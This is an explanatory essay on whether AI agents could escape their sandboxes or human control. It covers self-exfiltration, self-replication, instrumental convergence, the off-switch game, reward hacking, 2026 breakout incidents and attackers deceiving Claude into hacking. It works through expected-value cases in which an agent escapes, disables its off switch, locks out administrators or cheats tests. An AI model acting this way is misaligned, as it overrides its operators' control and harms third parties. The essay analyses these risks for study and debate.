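# Could AI Systems Escape Human Control by Breaking Out of Their Computing Environment?

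## What it would mean for an AI to leave its computer

An AI escape, in the current debate, is an event in which an AI system acts on or runs on computers that its operators had not authorized it to use. The fear that machines might escape human control is as old as computing. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey published in February. It became a practical matter much more recently. From May to September 2026, leading AI companies reported a series of cases in which their own systems went beyond approved limits, including the July break-in by OpenAI models at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the United Nations' scientific panel on AI treated the largest of these events as an early warning.

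Some people hold that an AI can never break out of its computer to harm people as long as people do not harm each other. Others hold that a capable system may act beyond its operators' intentions even if nobody wishes harm. Much of the disagreement comes from the terms "its computer" and "break out", which have several meanings, so this section starts with where an AI model is physically located.

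### Where the model is

A model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, the model weights, which training has produced. The file does nothing by itself. To use it, the developer loads it onto specialised chips in a data centre, where software feeds text in, runs the text through the numbers and gets more text out. Whoever has the file and enough hardware can run the model, which is why many developers guard it closely. (Others publish their weights. For those models there is little point in asking whether the file could get out, since anybody can download it.)

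Text alone changes little, so a developer or customer who wants a model to get work done wraps it in a second program that gives it tools, such as a command line or a browser. When the model's output contains a request to run a command, the program runs it and feeds the result back as new text, which the model takes into account in its next output. This loop may repeat hundreds of times. A model set up to pursue a task over many steps with tools is called an agent. Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. Investigators often read it first when they want to know why an agent did something odd.

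A careful operator runs the model's commands in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching other systems. *Sandboxing*, a guide to the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a setup in which the main program handles the model's requests, while the commands and code that those requests call for usually run in a separate environment. UK AISI classifies isolation by tooling (which tools the model has, and whether it can execute code at all), host (whether it can compromise the machine underneath) and network (what it can reach outside, including the internet). Each kind of isolation depends on software and settings, and people make mistakes in both. UK AISI built a test called SandboxEscapeBench because more advanced agents might find and exploit flaws in their sandboxes.

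The weights normally sit outside the sandbox, on the servers that run the model, and only the agent's commands run inside. So when journalists report that an AI got out of its sandbox, the agent's commands have reached a machine that the operator meant to keep off limits, but the weights usually haven't moved.

### Four events under one word

People use "escape" for at least four events. An invented example shows how far apart they are.

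Suppose a delivery company runs a model on its own servers and sets an agent to find out overnight why parcels arrive late. The sandbox gives the agent access to one database, but the records it needs are on a haulage firm's server. The agent finds a password that an employee left in an old file and uses it to log in to that server. This is a boundary breach, in which an agent acts on systems outside its sandbox while the model still runs on its operator's machines. An engineer reads the log in the morning and can easily stop the job, because the company still has the only copy of the model and controls the machines it runs on.

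Now suppose the agent had also copied the model's weights to a storage account outside the company. That would be self-exfiltration, a model copying its own weights to computers its operator does not control. It would be a serious security failure for the company, since a stranger who found the file could run the model. But the copy would do nothing until someone or something ran it, because a storage account has no chips to run it on.

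Self-replication goes further because the model sets up working copies of itself that can make more copies. In the example, the agent would have to rent suitable machines and start the copy, which would have to be able to do the same. UK AISI's RepliBench test divides self-replication into component abilities, including obtaining the weights, deploying on new computers and acquiring money or computing power. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) adds adaptation, the copy's ability to cope with whatever environment it lands in. Even successful replication could be brief. If the payment failed on the second day and the rental company switched off the machines, every outside copy would stop.

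Loss of control occurs when an AI acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop or correct it. This would happen if copies of an AI kept spreading to new machines faster than anyone could shut them down. It can also happen without an escape. If the delivery company had given its agent full rights over the ordering system, the agent could have changed the administrators' passwords to keep a scheduled update from interrupting its work. The staff would then be locked out of a system that was acting against their wishes, even though the agent had sent commands only where it was allowed to.

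Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, uses slightly different categories. Sourbut says that breaking out and breaking into other people's systems have already happened, and that full escape and insider infiltration remain hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

Writers define "loss of control" very differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the phrase for situations in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Uuk and colleagues apply it once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) collected definitions from across the field and found no consensus. One of its examples, from a bill before the US Senate, includes an AI that merely operates beyond the scope its designers intended. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) also uses a looser definition. In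 its experiments, the rate of loss of control was 55% when weakened constraints coincided with an unsafe action that the agent was able to carry out, and 0% without that combination. The 55% counts agents that exceeded their authorisation, for example by stepping outside their permitted scope, and not cases in which control was extremely costly or impossible to regain.

### Acting without a body

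A program in a data centre can affect the outside world without a body. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the channels through which a deployed system can do this, including internet connections, cloud computing and conversations with users. It also lists permissions that operators may grant, such as executing code, making payments, opening accounts online and communicating with other systems. Through a network, software can delete a hospital's appointment records. With money, it can rent computers or hire a contractor. It can also write to people, and those who believe its messages can take physical actions for it, such as entering a building.

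There are limits to what an agent could do over a network. *AI Isn't That Dangerous* (Gyges, 2026), one of the more forceful sceptical essays, points out that essential equipment such as a power substation is generally not on the internet, and that an intruder would have to get past a fence and an armed guard. That is a good reason to doubt that an agent could black out a country from a command line, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could do damage, since much of what hospitals, shops and software companies depend on can be reached over a network.

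### The two positions

The sceptical view combines three claims: that an AI cannot get out of its computer, that it would have no reason to, and that any harm starts with a person who means harm.

Published sceptics tend to defend one or two of these, in a more careful form than the slogan. On getting out, Gyges argues that people can unplug today's AI, which depends on them constantly for electricity, hardware and maintenance. On reasons, Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, argues that people imagine machines rising up because they credit them with human emotions and drives that machines lack. The thought about ill-meaning people has the most defenders. Hiltzik (2026), in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, argues that the humans behind the bots are the ones to worry about. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, sees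 a much higher risk in people training AI for destructive missions and sending it out on them. Harm that a person intentionally causes through an AI is usually called misuse. Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, argues that the word "rogue" lets companies avoid responsibility.

The case for skepticism is strong. A model is a file on machines that somebody owns, pays for and can switch off. Predicting text does not obviously give it ambitions. Talk of machines with minds of their own also helps companies avoid discussing their own decisions.

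Those who make the strongest opposing argument accept the point about emotions and base their case on training. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and as 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* puts it, "we actively reinforce them for being very aggressive" about solving the problems they get. A model trained this way may get a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. It may also seek access, money or computing power because these help with almost any task, which makes them instrumental goals. The delivery company's agent needed no grudge against the haulage firm to seek the password, because the password would help it complete its task. Misalignment is the general name for a model pursuing something, or using means, that its developers and users did not want.

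The computer scientist Stuart Russell has objected that people propose switching superintelligent machines off "as if superintelligent machines are too stupid to think of that possibility". He and Gyges do not quite contradict each other, since Russell is writing about machines far beyond human ability and Gyges about the AI of November 2026. Much of the public disagreement is similarly between people discussing AI systems of different abilities.

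An AI can escape and do harm that nobody intended only if it is able to get out and something leads it to do so. If either is impossible, the sceptic is right. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) builds similar reasoning into a formula. It scores a model on misaligned motives, operational capabilities and weakened control, then multiplies the three scores, so a zero on any of them gives a zero overall. Showing that an AI could get out of its sandbox therefore does not by itself refute the sceptic, who can still argue that the AI has no reason to leave.

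### What would count as a refutation

The evidence needed to refute a claim about AI escape depends on how strong the claim is. "An AI cannot ever do this" covers all possible systems, so a single counterexample disproves it. "It has not yet happened" covers only the record up to some date. "It is unlikely to happen" is a claim about probability, which one case can weaken but hardly refute.

Sceptics and their critics both switch between these claims. Higgins asserts that AI cannot "take independent actions", which belongs with the first. Gyges makes a claim about the present, and allows that an AI able to get its own electricity, parts and guarded warehouse would be some cause for worry. Franzen comes closer to the third, arguing that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably also value it, and that if it didn't, people would have other AIs to fight back with. A similar mistake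 is to treat weak evidence for a danger as a sign that the danger is small. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for loss of control, from models available up to mid-2025, as only "weakly plausible", but they state explicitly that this rating grades the quality of the studies and does not estimate probability.

The slogan includes the word "never", so one real case would refute it. A case counts if an AI acted outside the boundary its operators had set, somebody suffered harm as a result, and no operator, user or outsider who might have tampered with the system intended that harm.

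Many alarming things fail this test. A breakout inside a simulation fails because it harms no one. A criminal's successful use of an AI to rob a bank also fails, however autonomous the AI was, because the AI did what the criminal wanted. A breach that touched nothing of value refutes only the claim that an AI cannot get out. Surveys of worried experts don't count either, because they record opinions rather than events.

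Two kinds of case are harder. In the first, people contribute through carelessness, such as by misconfiguring a sandbox or leaving a log unread. Carelessness is a fault but not an intention to harm, so such cases do count against the slogan as worded. In the second, people told the agent to do something aggressive and it did it to the wrong party. Gyges emphasizes that the so-called rogue agents "were told to hack into things" and hacked the wrong ones. But what matters is whether anyone intended that particular harm to those particular people. A demolition crew that knocks down the wrong house has done harm that nobody intended, even though its job was to knock down houses.

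A sceptic might reply that "harm" should mean injury or death, and that a compromised server is only a nuisance. That claim is coherent but narrower than the slogan, and a sceptic who holds it should state the narrower definition before looking at the cases.

The reply does raise the important point that a single refutation would establish little. Stix and colleagues of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, place loss-of-control scenarios along two axes, severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They distinguish three degrees. A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but falls short of the economic threshold that the US government uses for national-level events. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly, but still possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent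 and maximally severe, as human extinction would be.

The delivery company's night-time login would be a minor Deviation. It would refute the claim that such things never happen, but it would give almost no support to the idea that an AI could cause a catastrophe, because the engineer stopped it and a catastrophe needs an AI that people cannot stop. Experts disagree sharply about whether such a catastrophe is plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes this disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Somebody can therefore accept that an AI has already done unintended harm outside its sandbox and still consistently think that extinction is far-fetched.

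## The argument that AI does harm only when people mean harm

Of the sceptic's three claims, the one about ill-meaning people has the best evidence behind it. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. An AI is a tool.
2. A tool acts only on a person's instruction.
3. So when an AI does harm, a person is doing harm by means of it.
4. So if people stopped harming each other, AI would harm nobody.

Someone can accept all four steps without thinking that AI is safe. They could regard it as the most dangerous weapon ever built and still hold that all the danger comes from the people using it.

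### Who holds it, and why

The second premise dates back at least to 1843, when Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". *Critical AI*, olivia.science's collection of resources for resisting AI hype, opens with the passage.

Illia Polosukhin, a modern defender of this argument, co-wrote a 2017 Google paper with seven others on the transformer, which CNBC Africa's *Illia Polosukhin On Inventing The Tech Behind Generative AI At Google* (2024) calls "the core concept that makes generative AI possible". Polosukhin argued in 2024 that an AI is a system with a goal, that people supply the goal, and that the system will therefore not destroy humanity unless somebody tells it to. This is a decent reason to doubt that an AI would adopt murder as its purpose, but a weaker reason to doubt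 that it could do harm while pursuing a harmless goal.

Hiltzik, a *Los Angeles Times* columnist, makes the broadest claim, that everything people attribute to an AI "boils down at some level to human activity". He includes AI's successes as well as its misdeeds, citing a mathematician and a biologist who say their own unpublished work lay behind results that AI companies announced as their models' discoveries. The companies dispute this. He also cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, of three ways AI might help cause extinction: nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. He says all three require human action, but the RAND researchers accepted that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out".

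This claim relies heavily on the words "at some level". A car crash also boils down to human activity at some level, since people built the car and the road. Hiltzik also maintains that the AI systems in this year's hacking episodes are "still under their handlers' control", while complaining that the handlers weren't paying attention. Both can be true only in the sense that a driver asleep at the wheel is still in control of the car because he could wake up and steer.

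Franzen's view fits this argument poorly. He gives the same practical advice, to worry about people, but he does so because he expects a very powerful AI to value humanity. An AI that acts on its own values is not a tool in the sense of the first premise. He also says only that such an AI "would not seek to exterminate us deliberately", which leaves room for accidents, and he sees great value in political and industry cooperation on AI security, so his view does not support "never".

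### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best evidence for the argument is misuse, and the best-known case became public in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company noticed in mid-September that somebody was using Claude Code, its tool for programming with the Claude models, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic spent ten days investigating the extent of the operation and banning accounts as it found them. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. China's foreign ministry replied that China does not support hacking.

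The group targeted roughly thirty organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, in which the attackers reached internal systems and took data.

People started the campaign and picked its victims. They built a program that split each attack into small technical tasks and handed these to copies of Claude, which did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours examining a target, finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it; a person then spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude worked through a stolen database for two to six hours, and a person needed five to twenty minutes to approve what to take. In a shorter account published alongside the full report, Anthropic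 says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this sort of work, so the attackers deceived it. They told Claude that it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security firm, and they kept each task small enough to look innocent by itself. Claude's unreliability also hindered them. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, reporting login details that didn't work and presenting publicly available information as discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

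Outsiders doubted parts of this account. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get the models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can". The Stack, a technology news site, reported a complaint that Anthropic had not released a single indicator of compromise, a technical trace that other defenders can use to check for the same intruder. It also reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the case that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. Anthropic hurt its own credibility by first announcing that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. A day later it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

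The complaint about missing evidence was fair, and the 80 to 90% figure remains Anthropic's own estimate. But later evidence has weakened the doubt about ability. Toby Murray, in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, warned at the time that defenders would be foolish to assume AI hacking would stay weak, and he was right. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes the same way of working among every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In one case, criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters took login tokens covering more than forty companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. In a separate analysis, Anthropic counted 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its rules on cyberattacks in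 the year to March 2026.

The dispute over the percentages hardly affects the argument that people are the source of harm, because on every version people chose the victims and wanted the data. If the critics are right that humans did more of the work, the case fits the argument even better. The 2026 cases look the same in this respect, since people still set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

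So misuse is real, common and growing, and anyone who ignores it to focus on runaway machines has the wrong priorities. But these cases can't show that misuse is the only way AI does harm. Anthropic's threat intelligence team looks for people who abuse its products, so its cases would all involve misuse even if AI also did harm in other ways.

### Meaning harm, being careless and being a cause

The argument's weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4. "A person is doing harm" can mean that the person wants the harm, or only that something the person did led to it. Step 3 is plausible mainly in the second sense, but step 4 follows only from the first.

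Lawyers have defined these differences because people's money and liberty depend on them. Roughly, someone *intends* a harm if they act in order to bring it about. They are *reckless* if they see the risk and take it anyway, and *negligent* if they fail to take the care a reasonable person would have taken, even if they didn't want the harm. Someone is a mere *cause* if the harm would not have happened without them but they neither wanted it nor had any reason to expect it.

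People can contribute to harm done by an AI without meaning harm. Suppose the delivery company's agent had corrupted the haulage firm's records when it logged in to the firm's server. A manager who had told the agent to wreck a competitor would have intended the harm. An engineer who had set the agent running overnight without checking what it could reach would have been negligent. The employee who wrote down the password years earlier, before the company had any agents, might have contributed without intending harm or being negligent.

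Older technologies have often caused harm that nobody intended. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses to at least six cancer patients, several of whom died. Its software contained errors, and the manufacturer had left out hardware safety locks that earlier models had. Everyone involved wanted the patients to get better, and the operators typed in the treatment the doctor had ordered, but the machine delivered something else.

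This case counts against the argument because the Therac-25 was plainly a tool. It had no goals, took no initiative and did nothing until somebody pressed a key. The first premise can therefore be true of a machine and the conclusion still false. Critics of the slogan only need to point out that tools can go wrong, without showing that AI is more than a tool.

One of the clearest counterexamples to this argument comes from a sceptic. Love (2016), in *Fear Humans, Not Artificial Intelligence*, imagines that the United States had put an AI in charge of its nuclear arsenal during the Cold War. A reactor melts down and the power grid fails. The AI detects the fallout and disruption and infers a Soviet attack. The president orders it to stand down, but his voice is shaky, so the AI concludes that somebody is coercing him and launches the missiles. Love's moral is that human incompetence, not an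 evil machine, would be to blame for the end of humanity. That seems right, but the AI in this story still kills everyone without anyone intending it.

A defender of the slogan could answer that there would have been no arsenal without the Cold War, so peace among people would have prevented the disaster. That answer works for the arsenal but not for Love's other comparison, an autopilot that malfunctions and kills a jet full of passengers, because airlines would fly even in a completely peaceful world.

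### Rivalry and carelessness

None of this refutes the weaker claim that human rivalry or carelessness lies behind every AI accident, which is close to what most careful sceptics believe. Love expected machines to be a threat only "when directed by humans by malice or through carelessness". By including carelessness, Love concedes that AI can do harm even when nobody means harm.

Many commentators have said much the same about the unintended break-ins of 2026. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blames the company for "sidelining very basic engineering practices" that would have prevented its incident. The computer scientist Cal Newport blames sloppiness. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, adds that words such as "wanting" and "conspiracy" distract readers from what the humans at OpenAI failed to do. Anthropic likewise attributed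 its own incidents to human error involving an evaluation partner, according to Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026).

This claim has considerable merit. Companies decide what to build, how quickly to release it and how well to isolate it during tests, and a company that fears its competitors has a reason to hurry. The claim also puts responsibility on people who can do something about the problem. Even those most frightened of AI agree with much of it. Franzen recounts that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with the warning that "neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon, who is on the other side of the argument about extinction, was accusing the companies of carelessness.

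The weaker claim cannot support the word "never". Peace might remove rivalry and some of the hurry it causes, but people would still misconfigure servers. If carelessness causes accidents, they will happen as long as careless people run capable agents, and only their number and severity are uncertain.

Even rare careless mistakes are likely to cause an accident if agents do enough jobs. Suppose each job given to an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident caused by a careless mistake, independent of the other jobs. The chance of at least one accident in *n* jobs is then 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, which is about 1% for a thousand jobs and above 99.99% for a million. The rate is invented, but the pattern holds for any rate above zero, and companies now run agents in very large numbers.

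The charge of carelessness also assumes that an AI system may do something its managers didn't ask for, which the slogan denies. Hiltzik objects that managers left AI systems to run unattended, but without that assumption, doing so would be no more negligent than leaving a hammer alone overnight. Khlaaf rejects the idea that the models had intentions of their own, and she may well be right, but her engineering precautions would still be precautions against the models' behaviour. Obsolete's *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know*, a commentary from the opposing camp, holds that the same incident shows AI models to be unpredictable, with risks that grow as they become more capable. The two explanations are compatible, though people treat them as rivals, because better engineering would have contained the agents and the agents' behaviour needed containing.

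The weaker claim may not be true of every accident. In the 1890s, the first people to work with X-rays burned their hands, and some later died of cancer, because nobody yet knew what the rays did to the body. It seems unfair to call them careless, at least for the first few months. AI developers also work with systems whose behaviour they can't fully predict, and some future accident may surprise even a team that took every precaution known at the time. One could reasonably reply that running a system one doesn't fully understand is itself careless, but that would make nearly all current AI development careless, as many of the people whom sceptics call doomers have been saying.

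### How far an AI is like a gun

The argument about AI has the same structure as "Guns don't kill people, people kill people," and the comparison is useful because it is partly right.

The argument is correct about blame. Fining or imprisoning a model would be as pointless as putting a gun on trial. The people who ran the espionage campaign are responsible for it, no matter how much of the work Claude did.

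The argument also shares two weaknesses with the gun slogan. First, a tool affects how much harm a malicious person can do. A furious person with a gun can kill more people than one without, and Anthropic reports that with AI "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Second, guns do harm even when nobody means any, since unintentional shootings kill several hundred Americans a year.

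The comparison with a gun fails because an agent leaves much more undecided when the person acts. A shooter chooses the target, the moment and the direction, and nothing is left to decide after the shot. A person who uses an agent supplies a goal, and the agent's output determines most of what happens next. In the espionage campaign, the operators named an organisation, and Claude selected which weaknesses to test, found which stolen passwords opened which systems, and identified which data had intelligence value. Whether or not the model has a mind, its output, rather than a person's decision, determined these steps.

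The espionage case differs in other ways from the use of a simple weapon. The operators had to give Claude a cover story, and Claude gave them invented passwords that it said worked, although they had every reason to want the truth. So even in the case that best fits the argument, the second premise is only roughly right, because the instructions influenced what Claude did without fully determining it.

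This made little moral difference in the spies' case. They wanted a break-in and didn't much care how it was done, so their bad intention covered whatever steps Claude took towards it. When the goal is harmless, there is no such intention. Nobody at the delivery company wanted a login to the haulage firm's server, and the agent reached that step by itself.

A defender might reply that the agent's steps belong to the people who trained it, because the training produced them. The training did cause those steps, and that may be a good reason to make developers pay for the damage. But no one at the developer picked that server or knew that the agent would log in to it. The law has long treated employers in a similar way. When a courier on his rounds knocks down a pedestrian, his employer may have to pay even though the employer didn't want the pedestrian hurt.

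An AI agent is most like a gun when a person approves each step, because someone has then at least looked at every action before it happens. The spies who used Claude in 2025 made perhaps half a dozen important decisions per campaign, and Claude worked for hours between them. The longer agents run between human decisions, the more they will do that no person specifically chose.

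## Whether an AI without desires would have a reason to get out

Nobody chose to have the delivery company's agent log in to the haulage firm's server. A sceptic can accept that and still wonder why the steps an agent takes without being told to would lead out of its sandbox rather than somewhere harmless. Prisoners break out because they hate being locked up, but as far as anybody knows, a model doesn't hate anything, so it seems to have no reason to leave.

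### Intelligence without instincts

The best-known version of this argument is *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun. They argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our ancestors. Among violent primates, intelligence helped individuals gain status and leave offspring. Natural selection also gave even the simplest animals an instinct to stay alive. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they can be intelligent without having that instinct, and they will pursue whatever goals people set for them. Zador and LeCun also point to orangutans, which are among the cleverest animals but live mostly alone, and whose females don't seek dominance.

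Amanda Gefter repeats the argument in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), writing that tales of AI developing a will to survive "say more about us than they do about language models". Cashmore agrees that machines lack human drives. But living things survived for billions of years before any of them consciously wanted to, and Cashmore concedes that an unfeeling system could develop a tendency to preserve itself if it rewrote its own code to compete for resources.

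Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a fear of death, but they rule out only inherited instinct as a source of self-protective behaviour. Language models learn from text written by humans, who evolved that instinct, and might protect themselves by imitation. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), though sceptical of takeover stories, notes that this text expresses a great diversity of human goals and values. An agent might also protect itself in order to finish its task. When agents in the test *SurvAIval* (2026) protected themselves, they gave the task as a reason 30% of the time, compared with 37% for what would happen to the agent itself and 19% for the effect on other people. Stated reasons can't establish motives, though, and Uuk and colleagues consider the earlier evidence of self-preservation weak.

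### Reasons that come from the task

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had answered the argument from evolution more than a decade before Zador and LeCun made it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argues that AI systems with harmless goals may still behave harmfully, because certain tendencies will appear in almost any advanced system "unless explicitly counteracted". Applied to escape, the reasoning runs:

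1. A system selects its actions by how well they serve some goal.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more access, money, computing power and running time.
3. So a system that can foresee the effects of its actions will tend to select actions that obtain these things.
4. If what it needs lies outside its sandbox, some of those actions will lead outside.

Omohundro's favourite example is a chess program, because it sounds harmless. A program can't play chess while it is off, so one with the goal of playing good chess has a reason to avoid being turned off. More computers would improve its play, so it also has a reason to acquire them. In a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro predicted that a sufficiently powerful chess robot would try to break into other machines and copy itself. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) answers the objection that this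 reasoning applies only to evolved creatures by arguing that it applies to anything trying to accomplish something, including committees and companies.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Zador and LeCun similarly say that intelligence doesn't supply the goal. They disagree with Bostrom about the second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that some things help with such a wide range of goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. On this view, an agent that places no value on its own survival would, under fairly wide conditions, still protect itself as a means to another goal.

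Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge like hunger. People feel no drive to fill out their tax returns, but most do it because trouble with the tax office would interfere with nearly everything else they want. An AI could similarly have a reason to stay running or obtain a password because doing so would help it achieve its other goals, even if it had no emotions.

Stuart Russell's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016) describes a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. The robot can't complete the task if it is switched off, which gives it a reason to disable its own off switch. Russell made the argument more precise in a 2019 Facebook exchange, which a reader preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In this version, the robot is rewarded only for delivering the coffee, a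 nearby human has a small probability ε of switching it off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. The robot succeeds with probability 1 − ε if it leaves the button alone and with certainty if it presses it, so pressing is the better choice for any ε above zero, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct.

Zador objected that pressing the button is not the best plan in the real world, since people would retaliate. Russell answered that it is the best plan in the model as he defined it. Both are right, because the model includes no penalty for pressing the button. If pressing brings a penalty *c* with probability *d*, the robot should press only when ε is greater than *dc*. Russell's model therefore shows that self-protection can arise without an instinct for it, though, as Zador's objection implies, how often it arises depends on the values of ε, *c* and *d*.

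### When leaving is worth it

The same arithmetic applies to sandboxes. Suppose the delivery company's agent scores 1 if it explains the late parcels and 0 if it doesn't. Let *p* be its chance of success inside the sandbox and *q* its chance if it leaves. If it leaves, it expects a penalty *c* with probability *d*. Staying is worth *p* and leaving is worth *q* − *dc*, so an agent that selects the higher value leaves when

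*q* − *dc* > *p*.

The numbers below are invented, with *c* = 1 throughout.

| Situation | *p* | *q* | *d* | *q* − *dc* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sandbox lacks the records | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | Leaves |
| The sandbox has the records | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | Stays |
| It lacks the records, but the company monitors closely | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 | Stays |
| It has the records, but the agent is very good at breaking in | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.94 | Leaves |

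In the first case the agent has only a one-in-twenty chance of success outside, but it leaves because it has no chance at all inside. Nothing in the calculation stands for a wish to be free. If somebody put the haulage firm's records into the sandbox, the reason to leave would disappear. (Investigators later found that impossible tasks had helped to drive the misconduct behind the July break-in at Hugging Face.)

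The second case supports the sceptics. An agent that can do its job where it is has little to gain from leaving, and most of the jobs people give to agents are probably like this. The fourth case is less comforting, because the agent's high chance of succeeding inside the sandbox protects the haulage firm only while the agent is bad at breaking in.

The formula also gives no value to respecting the sandbox boundary itself, so only the risk of a penalty keeps the agent inside. Developers try to train models to respect such limits even when nobody is watching. If that training makes leaving count as a loss of *k*, whether or not anyone notices, the agent leaves only when *q* − *dc* − *k* > *p*. A *k* of 0.05 would keep it inside in the first case. Much of the dispute is about whether developers can make *k* large enough and keep it large in situations they didn't foresee.

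### Why developers might get the objective wrong

In the 2019 exchange, LeCun said he understood instrumental convergence, but that it would matter only if people clever enough to build superintelligent machines were stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He wrote that cars without brakes would kill people too, which is why cars have brakes. He also argued that the coffee robot's reason to protect itself ends once it has delivered the coffee.

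That last point holds for many everyday tasks, but not quite all of them. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could go on acquiring resources to recheck its count, as long as checking cost it nothing and it had nothing better to do. Real agents pay for their computing time, so I would not rely heavily on this example. A more serious problem is that the delivery company's agent breaks in before it has finished its task. It will have no reason to break in again afterwards, but that does little to help the haulage firm.

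LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, since the company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the episode unremarkable, because people had noticed the side effects and corrected them. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but that Russell was not.

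Modern training makes the problem harder than the comparison with brakes suggests, because developers don't program a model's objective directly. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the weights to make whatever the high-scoring attempts had in common more likely. Reward hacking arises when the grader scores only results, because training then strengthens every method that produced a good result, including methods the developers would have forbidden if they had thought of them.

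Suppose developers train a model to repair faulty programs and use automatic tests to decide whether each repair worked. In a thousand attempts, the model repairs the fault 20 times. In another 30 attempts, it leaves the fault alone and makes the program print exactly the answers the tests check for. All 50 attempts get full marks, so 60% of the attempts that training reinforces are cheating. Cheating then becomes more common, even though nobody asked for it. If a task is so hard that no honest attempt succeeds, the only attempts that training can reward are ones that cheat.

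In the 2008 talk, Omohundro described a chess robot whose goal is to make the number in its "games won" register as large as possible. The robot has no need to play chess, because it can just increase the number. His remedy was to define the goal by what people want to happen in the world, which is good advice but hard to follow. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) observe that nobody can specify in advance a reward that encourages the right behaviour in every situation. They compare this to commercial contracts, which never cover everything that might happen.

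Developers can penalise the cheating they find. But the grader will still reward any cheating it misses, so training may favour cheating that is harder to spot.

Reward hacking can also lead an agent to leave its sandbox with less planning than Omohundro had in mind. A model that has earned high scores by working around obstacles may work around a network restriction more out of habit than as part of a plan, without making anything like the comparison of *p* and *q*.

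### The off-switch game

Russell doesn't think people can solve the problem by writing a better objective. He proposes a machine that aims only to realise human values and is never completely certain what they are. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues tested this idea in a small mathematical game.

A robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to a human. The human knows *U*, but the robot knows only how likely each possible value is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or defer by proposing the action and letting the human allow it or press the off switch. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human.

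If the robot decides alone, the best it can expect is max(E[*U*], 0), where E means the average over the possibilities. If it defers to a rational human, she allows the action only when *U* is positive, so the robot can expect E[max(*U*, 0)]. The value of deferring is the difference:

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

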